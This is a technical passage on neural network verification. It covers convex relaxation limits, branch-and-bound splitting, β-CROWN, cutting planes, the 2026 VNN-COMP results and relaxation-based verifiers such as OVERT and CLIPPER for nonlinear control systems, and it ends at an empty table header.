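Relaxing the two-neuron controller one neuron at a time loses a dependence between neurons in the same way. The outputs z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x) always satisfy z₁ − z₂ = x, but the triangle relaxations don't enforce this equation because each involves only one output. Relaxing both ReLUs jointly to their convex hull preserves it, since a linear equation that holds at every point of a set also holds throughout the set's convex hull. The next state x − z₁ + z₂ is then exactly 0.

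### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019 it was unclear whether verifiers of this kind gave loose bounds because they solved the relaxed problem badly or because the relaxation itself was too loose. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tried to determine which in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" showed that the LP-based verifiers existing at the time all relax each layer's activations separately, given an interval for every neuron's input. No such method can beat the best relaxation of this type, which for ReLUs is the triangle. The paper also proved that taking the dual of the original problem without relaxing it first gives the same bound as this best relaxation for common activation functions, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

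They then measured how much a perfect solver would gain. Their most thorough method used LPs to compute every neuron's range, then solved the final LP exactly. They compared it with a fast method that used fixed slopes, a MILP solver with a one-hour limit, and an attack that searches for counterexamples. The experiments used small image classifiers and took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

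The table shows some of Salman and colleagues' results for handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies after some change of at most ε to each pixel. A verifier gives an upper bound on this percentage by counting as misclassified every image it can't certify. Where the MILP solver ran out of time, the table gives the range the solver had established.

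| Training | ε | Ordinary error | Robust error (MILP) | Bound from the best LP | Bound from the fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On relaxed bounds | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On relaxed bounds | 0.2 | 15.72% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
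| On relaxed bounds | 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the third row, solving the relaxation perfectly improved the bound by about 10 percentage points but left it at least 27 points above the true value, so most of the looseness came from the triangles.

A second experiment measured the largest ε each method could certify, using ten images per dataset. For digit classifiers trained normally or on attacked images, the certified values were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded. Part of that gap may be due to the attack, which can miss smaller changes that would also fool the classifier.

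The percentages come from classifiers with hundreds of inputs, so they can't be used to predict results for a controller with two or four. The theorem still applies to controllers because it doesn't depend on what the network is used for.

### Rewriting the network

Many different networks compute max(x, y), and the triangle relaxation might give tighter bounds on one of the others. Baader and colleagues asked which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation analyses precisely, meaning that it gives the exact minimum and maximum on every box in the function's domain.

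For functions of one input, every monotone piecewise linear function can be computed by some network on which interval arithmetic is precise, but no network computing |x| has this property. With the triangle relaxation, such a network also exists for every convex piecewise linear function. Relaxing a whole layer jointly extends this to all continuous piecewise linear functions. The paper left open whether the triangle relaxation also covers all of them.

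Baader and colleagues prove that with just two inputs, the triangle relaxation is already inexact for every finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y). Their proof considers a small region around a point on the line x = y. Because a finite network has finitely many kinks, the point can be chosen so that every ReLU in the region is either stable or switches exactly on that line. The whole network can then be replaced by a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y) without loosening the relaxation. The only such function that equals the maximum is the network that gave 1.5.

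The theorem rules out exactness on every box at once, which is easy to misread as failure on each box. On the unit square alone, one extra ReLU is enough:

1 − ReLU(1 − x − ReLU(y − x))

This equals max(x, y) on the square, because the extra ReLU only clips values above 1 and max(x, y) never exceeds 1 there. The ReLU's output is at least 0 even in the relaxed problem, so the upper bound is now exactly 1. The lower bound is still 0. But on the smaller box where x and y lie in [0, 1/2], the extra ReLU is stable and has no effect, so the upper bound is 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5.

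The theorem also concerns only exact bounds. Baader and co-authors had earlier shown that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds that are correct to within that tolerance on every box.

### Relaxing several neurons or layers together

Joint relaxations solved both of the small examples, but they also have limits. *Expressivity of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies the strongest possible relaxation that works one layer at a time. For each layer, it computes the convex hull of all the layer's inputs and outputs together, over the region that the earlier layers' constraints allow. This already takes a lot of computation for large networks.

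The relaxation still isn't always exact. In an example from Mao and colleagues, the first layer maps the square [−1, 1]² to a region that contains the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum over that region is 1. But any convex region containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the value is 0, so the lower bound is at most 0 and the error is at least 1. Multiplying the output weights by 100 raises the error to at least 100. Mao and colleagues prove that, for any convex polytope of inputs with more than one point, some network has an error above any chosen threshold.

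They also show that relaxing several layers together can still leave an arbitrarily large error, for any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%. They construct such a network by inserting layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until the two halves of the original network are too far apart for a joint relaxation to link them directly. Relaxing all layers at once is exact, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem.

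The NP-hardness results did not rule out a relaxation that is exact when given enough time on each layer. These theorems do, whether or not P = NP. They are weak evidence about typical networks, though, because their counterexamples were built to make the relaxation fail.

Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any network and any fixed region, there is an equivalent network on which the layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Their proof appends ReLUs that clip the output to its exact range, which must be known in advance, so the construction is no use as a verification method. They present this as something single-neuron relaxations can't do, citing the theorem on max(x, y), but the comparison seems wrong. That theorem demands a single network that is exact on every box, while theirs fixes the region first. For a fixed region, clipping also makes the triangle relaxation exact, as it did on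 the unit square, and it even works with interval arithmetic.

The two relaxations differ when the region can vary. If the relaxation treats one ReLU jointly with all of its layer's inputs, the original one-ReLU network for max(x, y) gives exact bounds on every box inside the unit square. Baader and colleagues proved that no network for max(x, y) does this with the triangle relaxation.

### What tighter relaxations cost

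The cheapest of these improvements keeps to one ReLU at a time but uses the separate inputs to its weighted sum, as the inequality z ≤ 1 − x did. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* describes the tightest such relaxation over a box. It can require exponentially many inequalities, but an LP solver can start with the triangle and add only the inequalities that its current solution violates. A fast propagation method that used some of them gave better results than any method restricted to triangles could. (This paper calls its relaxation "single-neuron", while Mao and colleagues class a similar one as multi-neuron. The impossibility theorem for max(x, y) doesn't apply to it under either name.)

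Adding the same inequalities to an exact MILP leaves its answer unchanged but tightens its LP relaxation, so the solver generally has fewer cases to examine. The extra constraints also make each LP slower to solve, so the total time can rise or fall.

Another family of methods, beginning with k-ReLU, relaxes up to k unstable neurons of a layer together. This captures equations such as z₁ − z₂ = x. The relaxation has to enclose up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off neurons, so k must stay small and the choice of groups matters. Relaxing neurons together doesn't help with every kind of lost dependence. The network for max(x, y) has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and still gives 1.5, as Mao and colleagues note.

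Semidefinite programs go further by adding products of variables. The equation z = max(0, y) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0

The last condition contains the products z² and zy. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. This requirement is convex, and every matrix of actual products satisfies it. In effect, each number in the network becomes a vector, and the relaxation is exact only when all the vectors lie along one line. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) uses this collinearity condition to explain why semidefinite bounds, though tighter than LP bounds, can be inexact even with a single hidden layer. To reduce the gap, it adds constraints formed by multiplying pairs of linear constraints.

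Researchers have since proved that relaxations are exact in some special cases. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) covers one-layer networks in which each neuron shares inputs with at most one other neuron, under a further condition on the objective. Few controllers qualify, because every first-layer neuron usually receives the whole state.

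The main drawback is the size of the matrix, which contains about half a million different products when it has one row for each of 1,000 neurons. Li and colleagues add that semidefinite methods make little use of graphics processors and typically scale poorly.

For some problems, bound propagation can get part of the benefit without a large semidefinite program. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) considers inputs that lie in a ball instead of a box, and illustrates the difference with −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1. Ordinary propagation encloses the disc in a square and gets the lower bound

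−(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1

Over the disc, this is never below about −1.71. The semidefinite relaxation takes into account that x₁ and x₂ can't both be 1, which improves the constant from −1 to −1/√2 and the bound to −√2, or about −1.41, the true minimum. In n dimensions, this constant improves by at most a factor of √n. The paper proves that its relaxation of the ReLU layer is exact for balls centred at zero.

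### Training networks that are easier to bound

One can also tighten the relaxation by changing how the network is trained. Certified training adjusts the weights to reduce a relaxed bound on the worst error over a whole region around each example, whereas ordinary training reduces only the error on the examples themselves. Certified training favours weights that keep neurons stable or their intervals narrow. Li and colleagues describe the same approach for controllers.

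In Salman and colleagues' results at ε = 0.1, the LP bound was within 3 points of the exact robust error for the network trained on relaxed bounds, but at least 27 points off for the network trained on attacked images. The MILP solver also finished within its time limit on the networks trained on relaxed bounds.

Training on relaxed bounds raised the error on unmodified images. At ε = 0.1 the error was 4.09%, compared with 3.33% for the network trained on attacked images and 2.05% for ordinary training. More than half of the increase over ordinary training also occurred with attacked images, so that part may come from making the network robust. At ε = 0.3, the network trained on relaxed bounds had an almost exact LP bound but misclassified 39% of unmodified images, which makes it of little use as a classifier.

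Training with tighter relaxations doesn't necessarily produce better networks. Baader and colleagues report that, as of 2023, all the leading certified training methods used interval arithmetic, the loosest relaxation, even though it severely reduces ordinary accuracy. They cite work that attributes this to tighter relaxations giving bounds that are harder to minimise, because they can jump or react too sharply when the weights change.

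These figures on misclassified digits can't be used to estimate how much performance a controller would lose, because that loss would appear as slower recovery or a larger steady error.

Restricting the architecture has a more predictable drawback. The non-negative weights of an input-convex network guarantee an exact minimum, but the network can then represent only convex functions, or concave ones if its output is negated. A controller that pushes in proportion to the pendulum's angle until it reaches the torque limits of −2 and 2 is neither, because its graph bends in opposite directions at the two limits. In less clear cases, Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira suggest training three small networks to see whether either type of restricted network is nearly as accurate as an unrestricted one: an unrestricted network, an input-convex one, and an input-convex one trained on the negated target. In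 their three case studies, on food aid, oil wells and wine blending, the restricted networks matched the accuracy of ordinary ones.

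## Recovering exactness by splitting and cutting

When one relaxation over the whole input region is too loose, a verifier can divide the region into cases and relax each case separately. Neurons have narrower ranges within each case, so their triangles are smaller and some disappear. This method, called branch and bound, can settle questions that no single relaxation can, but the number of cases may grow exponentially.

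### The branch-and-bound loop

Suppose we want to prove that an output y stays above some threshold. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved cases, which at first contains only the whole region, and repeats four steps:

1. Compute a relaxed lower bound on y for each case.
2. Discard every case whose bound is above the threshold, since it can't contain a counterexample.
3. Run the network on some inputs from the remaining cases, and return "violated" if any of them is a counterexample.
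4. Split the remaining cases into smaller ones.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds. The proof only requires that the cases together cover the whole region, so a poor choice of split wastes time but can't make the verifier unsound.

Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex and Planet, are versions of this loop with different bounds and different splits. Their running example is

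y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs in [−2, 2], and the task is to prove that y > −5. The function equals −|x₁ + x₂|, so its true minimum is −4 and the property holds. Interval arithmetic lets both ReLUs reach 4 at once and gives a bound of −8. If we halve the range of x₁, the bound is −6 in both halves. If we then halve the range of x₂, it is −4 in all four quarters, which completes the proof after seven bound calculations. The triangle relaxation gives −4 immediately, without any splits. A verifier can therefore choose between many cheap bounds and a few expensive ones.

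### Splitting inputs and splitting neurons

The two-neuron controller had a next state of x − z₁ + z₂, where z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x). Over [−1, 1], the LP bounded the next state between −1/2 and 1/2, although its true value is always 0. Splitting the interval at x = 0 makes the bounds exact because both neurons are stable on each half. For x in [0, 1], z₁ = x and z₂ = 0, so the next state is x − x + 0 = 0. For x in [−1, 0], z₁ = 0 and z₂ = −x, so the next state is x − 0 − x = 0.

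Splitting elsewhere helps less. If we split at 0.2, the LP is exact on the right-hand piece, but both neurons stay unstable on [−1, 0.2], where the LP's bounds are −1/6 and 1/6. In general, the upper bound on an interval [−p, q] is pq/(p + q).

The alternative is to split on a neuron. One case fixes it on, which adds the constraints y ≥ 0 and z = y, and the other fixes it off, which adds y ≤ 0 and z = 0. In Bunel and colleagues' example, splitting on the first ReLU cuts the square along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0, where the function bends. Input splits can't follow that line because they only cut parallel to the axes.

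Splitting a neuron does not by itself narrow the ranges the verifier uses for the other neurons. In the controller, fixing the first neuron on gives x ≥ 0 and z₁ = x. If the verifier keeps the old range for the second neuron, its triangle still allows z₂ = 1/2 at x = 0, and the upper bound is still 1/2. The gap closes only if the verifier recomputes the second neuron's range using x ≥ 0. After an input split, the usual bound computation narrows the ranges of all the neurons.

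Neuron splitting always finishes, because the relaxation is exact once every unstable neuron is fixed, but input splitting may never finish. Suppose the controller starts in [−1, 2] and we want to prove that the next state is at most 0, halving the interval each time. The midpoints are 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on, and never exactly 0, so one piece always contains the kink in its interior and its bound is always slightly positive. Proving that the next state is at most 0.01 takes only seven splits. Input splitting therefore works when the property holds with some margin, and the margin largely determines how small the pieces must be.

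### Choosing which input to split

After a backward pass over a box, the verifier has a linear bound on the output,

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b

If wᵢ is the width of the box in dimension i, the term aᵢxᵢ varies by |aᵢ|wᵢ over the box. A common rule is to halve the box along the dimension where this product is largest. Suppose a box for the pendulum is 0.2 wide in angle and 2 wide in velocity, with coefficients of 3 and −0.5. The products are 0.6 and 1, so the rule splits the velocity, even though the angle has the larger coefficient. The rule takes almost no extra time, because the backward pass has already computed the coefficients.

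This rule is only a heuristic, because it measures how much the linear bound varies, not how loose the relaxation is. For the two-neuron controller, the best slope gave the bound 0·x + 1/2, where x has coefficient zero even though splitting x removes the whole error. If that controller had a second input with a small nonzero coefficient, the rule would split that input first.

### How β-CROWN uses a neuron's case

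Backward propagation ends by maximising a linear expression over a box, so there is no obvious way to include a constraint such as y ≥ 0 on a neuron deep inside the network. β-CROWN, the second half of α,β-CROWN, includes the constraint by adding a multiple of it to the expression.

Take the controller with its first neuron fixed on and the old range for the second. Substituting z₁ = x and the upper edge of the second triangle gives

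x⁺ ≤ x − x + (1 − x)/2 = (1 − x)/2

Over [−1, 1] this is largest at x = −1, where it equals 1. But this case excludes x = −1, since it requires x ≥ 0. For any multiplier β ≥ 0, the term βx is non-negative throughout the case, so adding it keeps the bound valid:

x⁺ ≤ (1 − x)/2 + βx = 1/2 + (β − 1/2)x

The maximum over the whole box is now 1/2 + |β − 1/2|, and setting β = 1/2 reduces it to 1/2. An LP solver would get the same value with x ≥ 0 as an explicit constraint.

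The same method tightens the second neuron's range. Its input is −x, and −x ≤ −x + βx. With β = 1 the right-hand side is 0, so the second neuron is off and the next state is exactly 0.

When the backward pass through a deep network reaches a fixed neuron, it adds β to the coefficient of y if the neuron is on, or subtracts β if it is off, and then continues as usual. For lower bounds, the signs are reversed. Each fixed neuron has its own multiplier β. Like the slopes α, these multipliers are weights in the LP's dual, so gradient steps can optimise both together.

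### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes some of the relaxation's false solutions without removing any real run. The inequality z ≤ 1 − x, which fixed the bound on max(x, y), is a cut. For the controller, adding z₁ − z₂ ≥ x brings the upper bound down to 0, as the split did, but without creating two cases. Bound propagation can use cuts as it uses neuron cases, by giving each one a non-negative multiplier.

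A verifier can also derive cuts from cases it has already proved. Suppose it has shown that no counterexample has neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy δ₁ ≤ δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the neurons' 0–1 variables. Adding this inequality as a cut removes real runs, but none that are counterexamples, so the final proof is still sound. The verifier can apply the cut to every other case, where it may rule out combinations that would otherwise have to be examined again.

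α,β-CROWN includes two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. Its developers describe a related improvement in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It removes the parts of a case that the current bounds already prove safe, then tightens the neurons' ranges over what is left. They say that it can reduce the problem size and running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controlled system settles at its target.

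### How the cost grows

Dividing each of d inputs into ten parts produces 10ᵈ boxes, which is 100 for the pendulum, a million for a system with six state variables and 10²⁰ for one with twenty. Branch and bound usually needs far fewer, because it splits only the boxes it can't yet settle, but the worst case is exponential in the number of inputs. Neuron splitting can produce 2ⁿ cases for n unstable neurons.

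Most of those 2ⁿ cases are impossible when there are few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line, and n lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. For 300 neurons this is 45,151, whereas 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. With d inputs, the number of pieces grows at most like nᵈ, which is polynomial in the layer's width n when d is fixed. Depth is a bigger problem because each new layer can cut every existing piece again. Even with one input, two neurons per layer can double the number of pieces at every layer. This is consistent with the result that verification is NP-complete even when no hidden layer has more than four neurons.

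In practice, the difficulty of verification depends on more than network size. Bunel and colleagues found that the same network can be easy or hard to verify, depending on the size of the input region. A tool called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes, by making stable neurons unstable.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent measurements. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about image classifiers with certified training, and ran out of time on 5% of them. On one dataset, widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3% for the smaller of two input regions. For the larger region, with networks trained for that region, the share stayed at 1.3%.

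Input splitting suits low-dimensional controllers. Their state often has only two to six variables, so the number of boxes stays manageable, and a graphics processor can bound many of them at once. Smaller boxes also tighten the relaxation of curved functions in the dynamics, such as the pendulum's sine, whereas fixing a ReLU doesn't do this directly. Image classifiers have too many inputs to split this way. A small colour image has 3,072, and halving each range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Bunel and colleagues developed their neuron-splitting strategy for such networks, where input splitting often fails.

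### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on rented hardware of equal cost. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 questions in 24 benchmarks, on networks with a few hundred to 138 million parameters. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limits, which averaged a little over two minutes per question. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores 0.

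The table shows the four highest-scoring tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one. The last column also counts cases where a tool reported a violation without giving a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
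| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what splitting and cutting contribute. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if the bounds are too loose. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Some of the difference is due to SuperSimple running without a graphics processor.

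α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 questions, but the benchmarks have changed too much for a comparison between years. In both years, the organisers concluded that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, does this too. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

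The wrong-answer column understates the number of unsound proofs. The organisers reject a "safe" answer only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof that nobody refutes counts as correct. SobolBox, for example, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and an optimiser, and returns "safe" if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound. The organisers gave it credit for 1,122 of them in 2025 and counted 55 wrong answers against it. In 2026 they gave it credit for 204 and counted two wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having tools produce proofs that a separate program can check.

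Four of the main benchmarks involve controllers or advisory systems:

| Benchmark | Subject | Inputs | Parameters | Questions | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance advice for aircraft | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | about 90 s |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a quadrotor controller | 6 | 275 | 80 | about 27 s |
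| LinearizeNN | Linear approximations of an aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 900 s |

Together the four make up only 10% of the questions, so the 94% success rate mostly reflects other kinds of network. The questions in ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN concern the network alone. Those in the other two include the dynamics, but only check a condition on a single step. LSNC-ReLU also replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to approximate them, so a proof applies only to the approximation, as it did with the pendulum's approximated sine.

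### Policies in computer networks

*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of solver on policies that manage network traffic. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, CMARS allocates radio capacity, and Aurora adjusts the rate at which a computer sends data. The paper checks whole ranges of situations, for example whether a rise in measured throughput could ever make Pensieve choose a much lower video quality. Earlier work on such policies checked small changes around a particular situation.

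They put two copies of the policy into one problem and gave the second copy a slightly different input. Two of the policies have discrete actions, and for these they wrote a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions, such as 1080p from the first copy and 240p from the second. This division is exact and produced 6 to 210 queries per property. Each solver had 600 seconds per query.

No solver was best in every case. For the CMARS policies with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, only the MILP solver Gurobi settled every query. With three hidden layers, Gurobi began to time out. On one of those policies, Marabou, which uses logical case analysis, found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi, and on the other, α,β-CROWN settled every query. For the larger version of Pensieve, only two solvers could handle the architecture, and about 60% of the settled queries were settled by just one of them.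 The study lists only a 2.4 GHz Xeon processor as hardware, so α,β-CROWN probably ran without the graphics processor it was designed for.

Within α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs worked better than splitting neurons, even though CMARS has 19 inputs and Pensieve 25. Zangooei and colleagues also tightened α,β-CROWN's bounds by restricting them to possible counterexamples. Each query concerns only inputs that lead to a particular forbidden pair of actions, so the verifier can assume that condition while bounding earlier neurons. It imposes the condition with multipliers, much as β-CROWN does with the case assumed for a split neuron.

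Smaller networks were easier to verify. Halving the width of Pensieve's layers reduced its parameters from about 103,000 to 27,000 and left about 45% fewer queries unsettled, while the policy earned nearly the same reward in training.

The size of the input region mattered at least as much. When each of Aurora's nine inputs covered 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three properties. Over the full ranges, Marabou and α,β-CROWN timed out, while Gurobi found violations of every property. The first result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the proofs covered only about 4% of the volume of possible inputs (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). All the violations were in the other 96%.

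## Nonlinear dynamics and discrete actions

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its relaxation errors come only from the kinks. The dynamics of the system it controls are usually curved. The pendulum's next velocity contains sin θ, and a car's position changes by its speed times the cosine of its heading. Some controllers are curved too, because they use smooth activation functions such as tanh. A linear program can't express these functions exactly, even with 0–1 variables, so a verifier has to enclose them between lines or planes. The resulting error behaves differently from a ReLU's.

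### Lines around a curve

A secant is a line through two points of a graph, and a tangent touches the graph at one point. Sine is concave between 0 and π, meaning it bends downwards. Over any interval in that range, the secant between the endpoints lies below the curve, and every tangent lies above it. Where a function is convex, the tangent gives the lower bound and the secant the upper bound.

On [0, 1], the secant of sine is 0.841x. Its largest error is near x = 0.57, where it is 0.060 too low. The pendulum's next velocity contains 0.75 sin θ, so using the secant in place of sine adds an error of up to 0.045 to the velocity. If we split the interval in half and use a secant on each side, the largest errors are 0.008 on the left and 0.021 on the right. In general, the error of a secant over an interval of width w is at most Mw²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative.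 A tangent at the midpoint has the same error bound. Halving the interval therefore divides the bound by four, but no single line matches a curve exactly over an interval of positive width.

The secant can fail to bound the curve on an interval that contains an inflection point, where the curve changes from convex to concave. On [−1, 1], for example, the secant of sine is above the curve to the left of 0 and below it to the right. Li and colleagues use tangents for both bounds in this case. One valid upper bound for sine is the line 0.881x + 0.039, which meets the curve at x = −1 and is tangent to it near x = 0.49. This line is never more than 0.078 above the curve. By symmetry, 0.881x − 0.039 is a lower bound. The same construction works for tanh, which also changes from convex to concave at 0.

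### Products of two variables

Suppose x lies in [l₁, u₁] and y lies in [l₂, u₂]. Then x − l₁ and y − l₂ are both non-negative, so their product is too. Multiplying out (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0 gives a linear lower bound on xy. The other three ways of pairing a bound on x with a bound on y give one more lower bound and two upper ones:

xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂
xy ≥ u₂x + u₁y − u₁u₂
xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂
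xy ≤ l₂x + u₁y − u₁l₂

These are the McCormick inequalities, which date from 1976. *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) notes that no convex relaxation over the same box is tighter, and that they become exact if either variable's range shrinks to a point.

To find the largest error, let w₁ and w₂ be the widths of the two ranges, and let s and t be the fractions of the way that x and y are across them. The two lower bounds are too low by w₁w₂st and w₁w₂(1 − s)(1 − t), and the smaller of these errors is the one that counts. It is largest where the two are equal, since otherwise we could move the point to increase the smaller one. *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) makes the same observation about where the planes meet. The errors are equal when s + t = 1, which gives w₁w₂s(1 − s). This is largest at the centre of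 the box:

w₁w₂/4

The upper bounds have the same maximum error. On [−1, 1]² this error is 1, so at x = y = 0 the relaxation allows any product from −1 to 1. Halving both widths reduces the error to 1/4, and halving them again reduces it to 1/16. The error stays positive on any box with positive width in both directions.

Splitting a ReLU's input interval at 0 makes its linear relaxation exact, because the ReLU is linear on each side. A product of two variables isn't linear on any box, so splitting only reduces the relaxation's error. On [−1, 1]², reducing the largest error to 0.01 takes 100 boxes with sides of 0.2, and reducing it to 0.0001 takes 10,000 boxes.

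An LP can use all four inequalities at once, but bound propagation needs a single plane on each side. Li and colleagues point out that any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, and likewise for the upper bounds. On [−1, 1]², each lower plane is too low by 4 at one corner, while their average, the constant −1, is too low by at most 2. The limit of w₁w₂/4 applies only when both planes are used together.

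Squares should be treated separately from other products. *Enhancements of Discretization Approaches for Non-Convex Mixed-Integer Quadratically Constraint Quadratic Programming* (2023) shows that when y = x, the McCormick lower bounds on xy become the tangents to x² at the two ends of x's interval. On [−1, 1], these bounds allow the value used for x² to be −1 at x = 0. Adding the tangent at 0, x² ≥ 0, removes this error.

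Relaxing each product in a sum separately can lose more precision. For example, when x, y and z are all in [0, 1], relaxing each product in xy + xz + yz separately allows any total from 0 to 1.5 at the centre of the cube, while the convex hull of the whole sum allows only 0.5 to 1.5. *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (Boland, 2015) shows that the ratio between the widths of these two ranges has no constant bound that holds for all sums of products.

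Two common methods tighten the bound on a product xy. Gupte, Ahmed and colleagues describe dividing the range of one or both variables into pieces and building an envelope on each piece. *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* (2026) instead replaces the box formed by the two ranges with a smaller polygon that still contains every feasible pair (x, y). This helps when the other constraints exclude a corner of the box.

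### OVERT

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, turned these bounds into a verifier for whole control systems. OVERT first breaks the dynamics into small equations, each with at most one nonlinear function of one variable. For example, it can rewrite sin(x² + y − log z) as

v₁ = x²
v₂ = log z
v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂
output = sin v₃

Because a product has two variables, OVERT shifts both factors to make them positive and uses the identity xy = exp(log x + log y). This replaces the product with three one-variable functions, each of which needs its own bounds.

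OVERT bounds each curve with several line segments instead of one. It divides the curve at its inflection points, then uses secants on one side of each part and tangents on the other. It places the breakpoints to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. For secants, the best placement makes the curve's slope at each breakpoint equal to the slope of the line between the two neighbouring breakpoints. For x², this means equal spacing, so four secants over [−1, 1] are at most 0.0625 too high, compared with 1 for a single secant. A numerical error in placing the points makes the bound looser but not invalid, because a secant between any two points of a convex curve lies above the curve between them.

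These segments bring back 0–1 variables. For a convex function, an LP can require the output to be above all the tangents, but the output only has to be below the secant that applies at the current x, so the encoding has to select that secant. OVERT writes its bounds with max and min, encodes these much like ReLUs, and passes the dynamics and network together to the MILP solver Gurobi.

The encoding represents the network exactly but relaxes the dynamics. A proof therefore holds for the true discrete-time equations, unlike when Akintunde and colleagues replaced the sine with a trained network. A counterexample may still be a false alarm.

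In 2021, Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with NNV, which computes reachable sets, and dReal, a general solver for nonlinear constraints, with a 12-hour time limit. OVERT proved that a pendulum stays above about −15 degrees for 25 steps in 99 seconds by computing reachable sets, and in 77 seconds by checking directly whether any run violates the property. NNV took 483 seconds, and its sets were too loose to prove the property. dReal timed out. On a cart with a rotating weight, OVERT took 232 seconds with reachable sets and 79 seconds with the direct check, dReal took about three and a half hours, and NNV timed out. The comparison with NNV is not entirely fair, since NNV was designed for continuous-time systems and Sidrane and colleagues had to add the discrete-time support themselves.

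Each bound had enough segments to keep its relative error below 2%. Solving time depended much more on the 0–1 variables from the network than on those from the dynamics, so adding segments to a curve added relatively little time.

### OVERT's successors

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) introduced OvertPoly, which bounds products without using logarithms. For a term such as speed times the cosine of the heading, it bounds each factor on a grid, combines these bounds to bound the product at every grid point, and fills the space between the points with flat pieces. The result is still a MILP, but it keeps the shape of the two-variable function.

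*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which replaces the MILP with bound propagation and branch and bound on a graphics processor. CLIPPER bounds each curved term with one plane above and one below, with adjustable slopes, and it can split both neurons and ranges of states. The table gives some of the paper's results, with times in seconds, on problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools. OVERTVerify is the verifier built on OVERT, and CORA propagates curved sets through the dynamics and the network.

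| Problem | State variables | Steps | OVERTVerify | OvertPoly | CORA | CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
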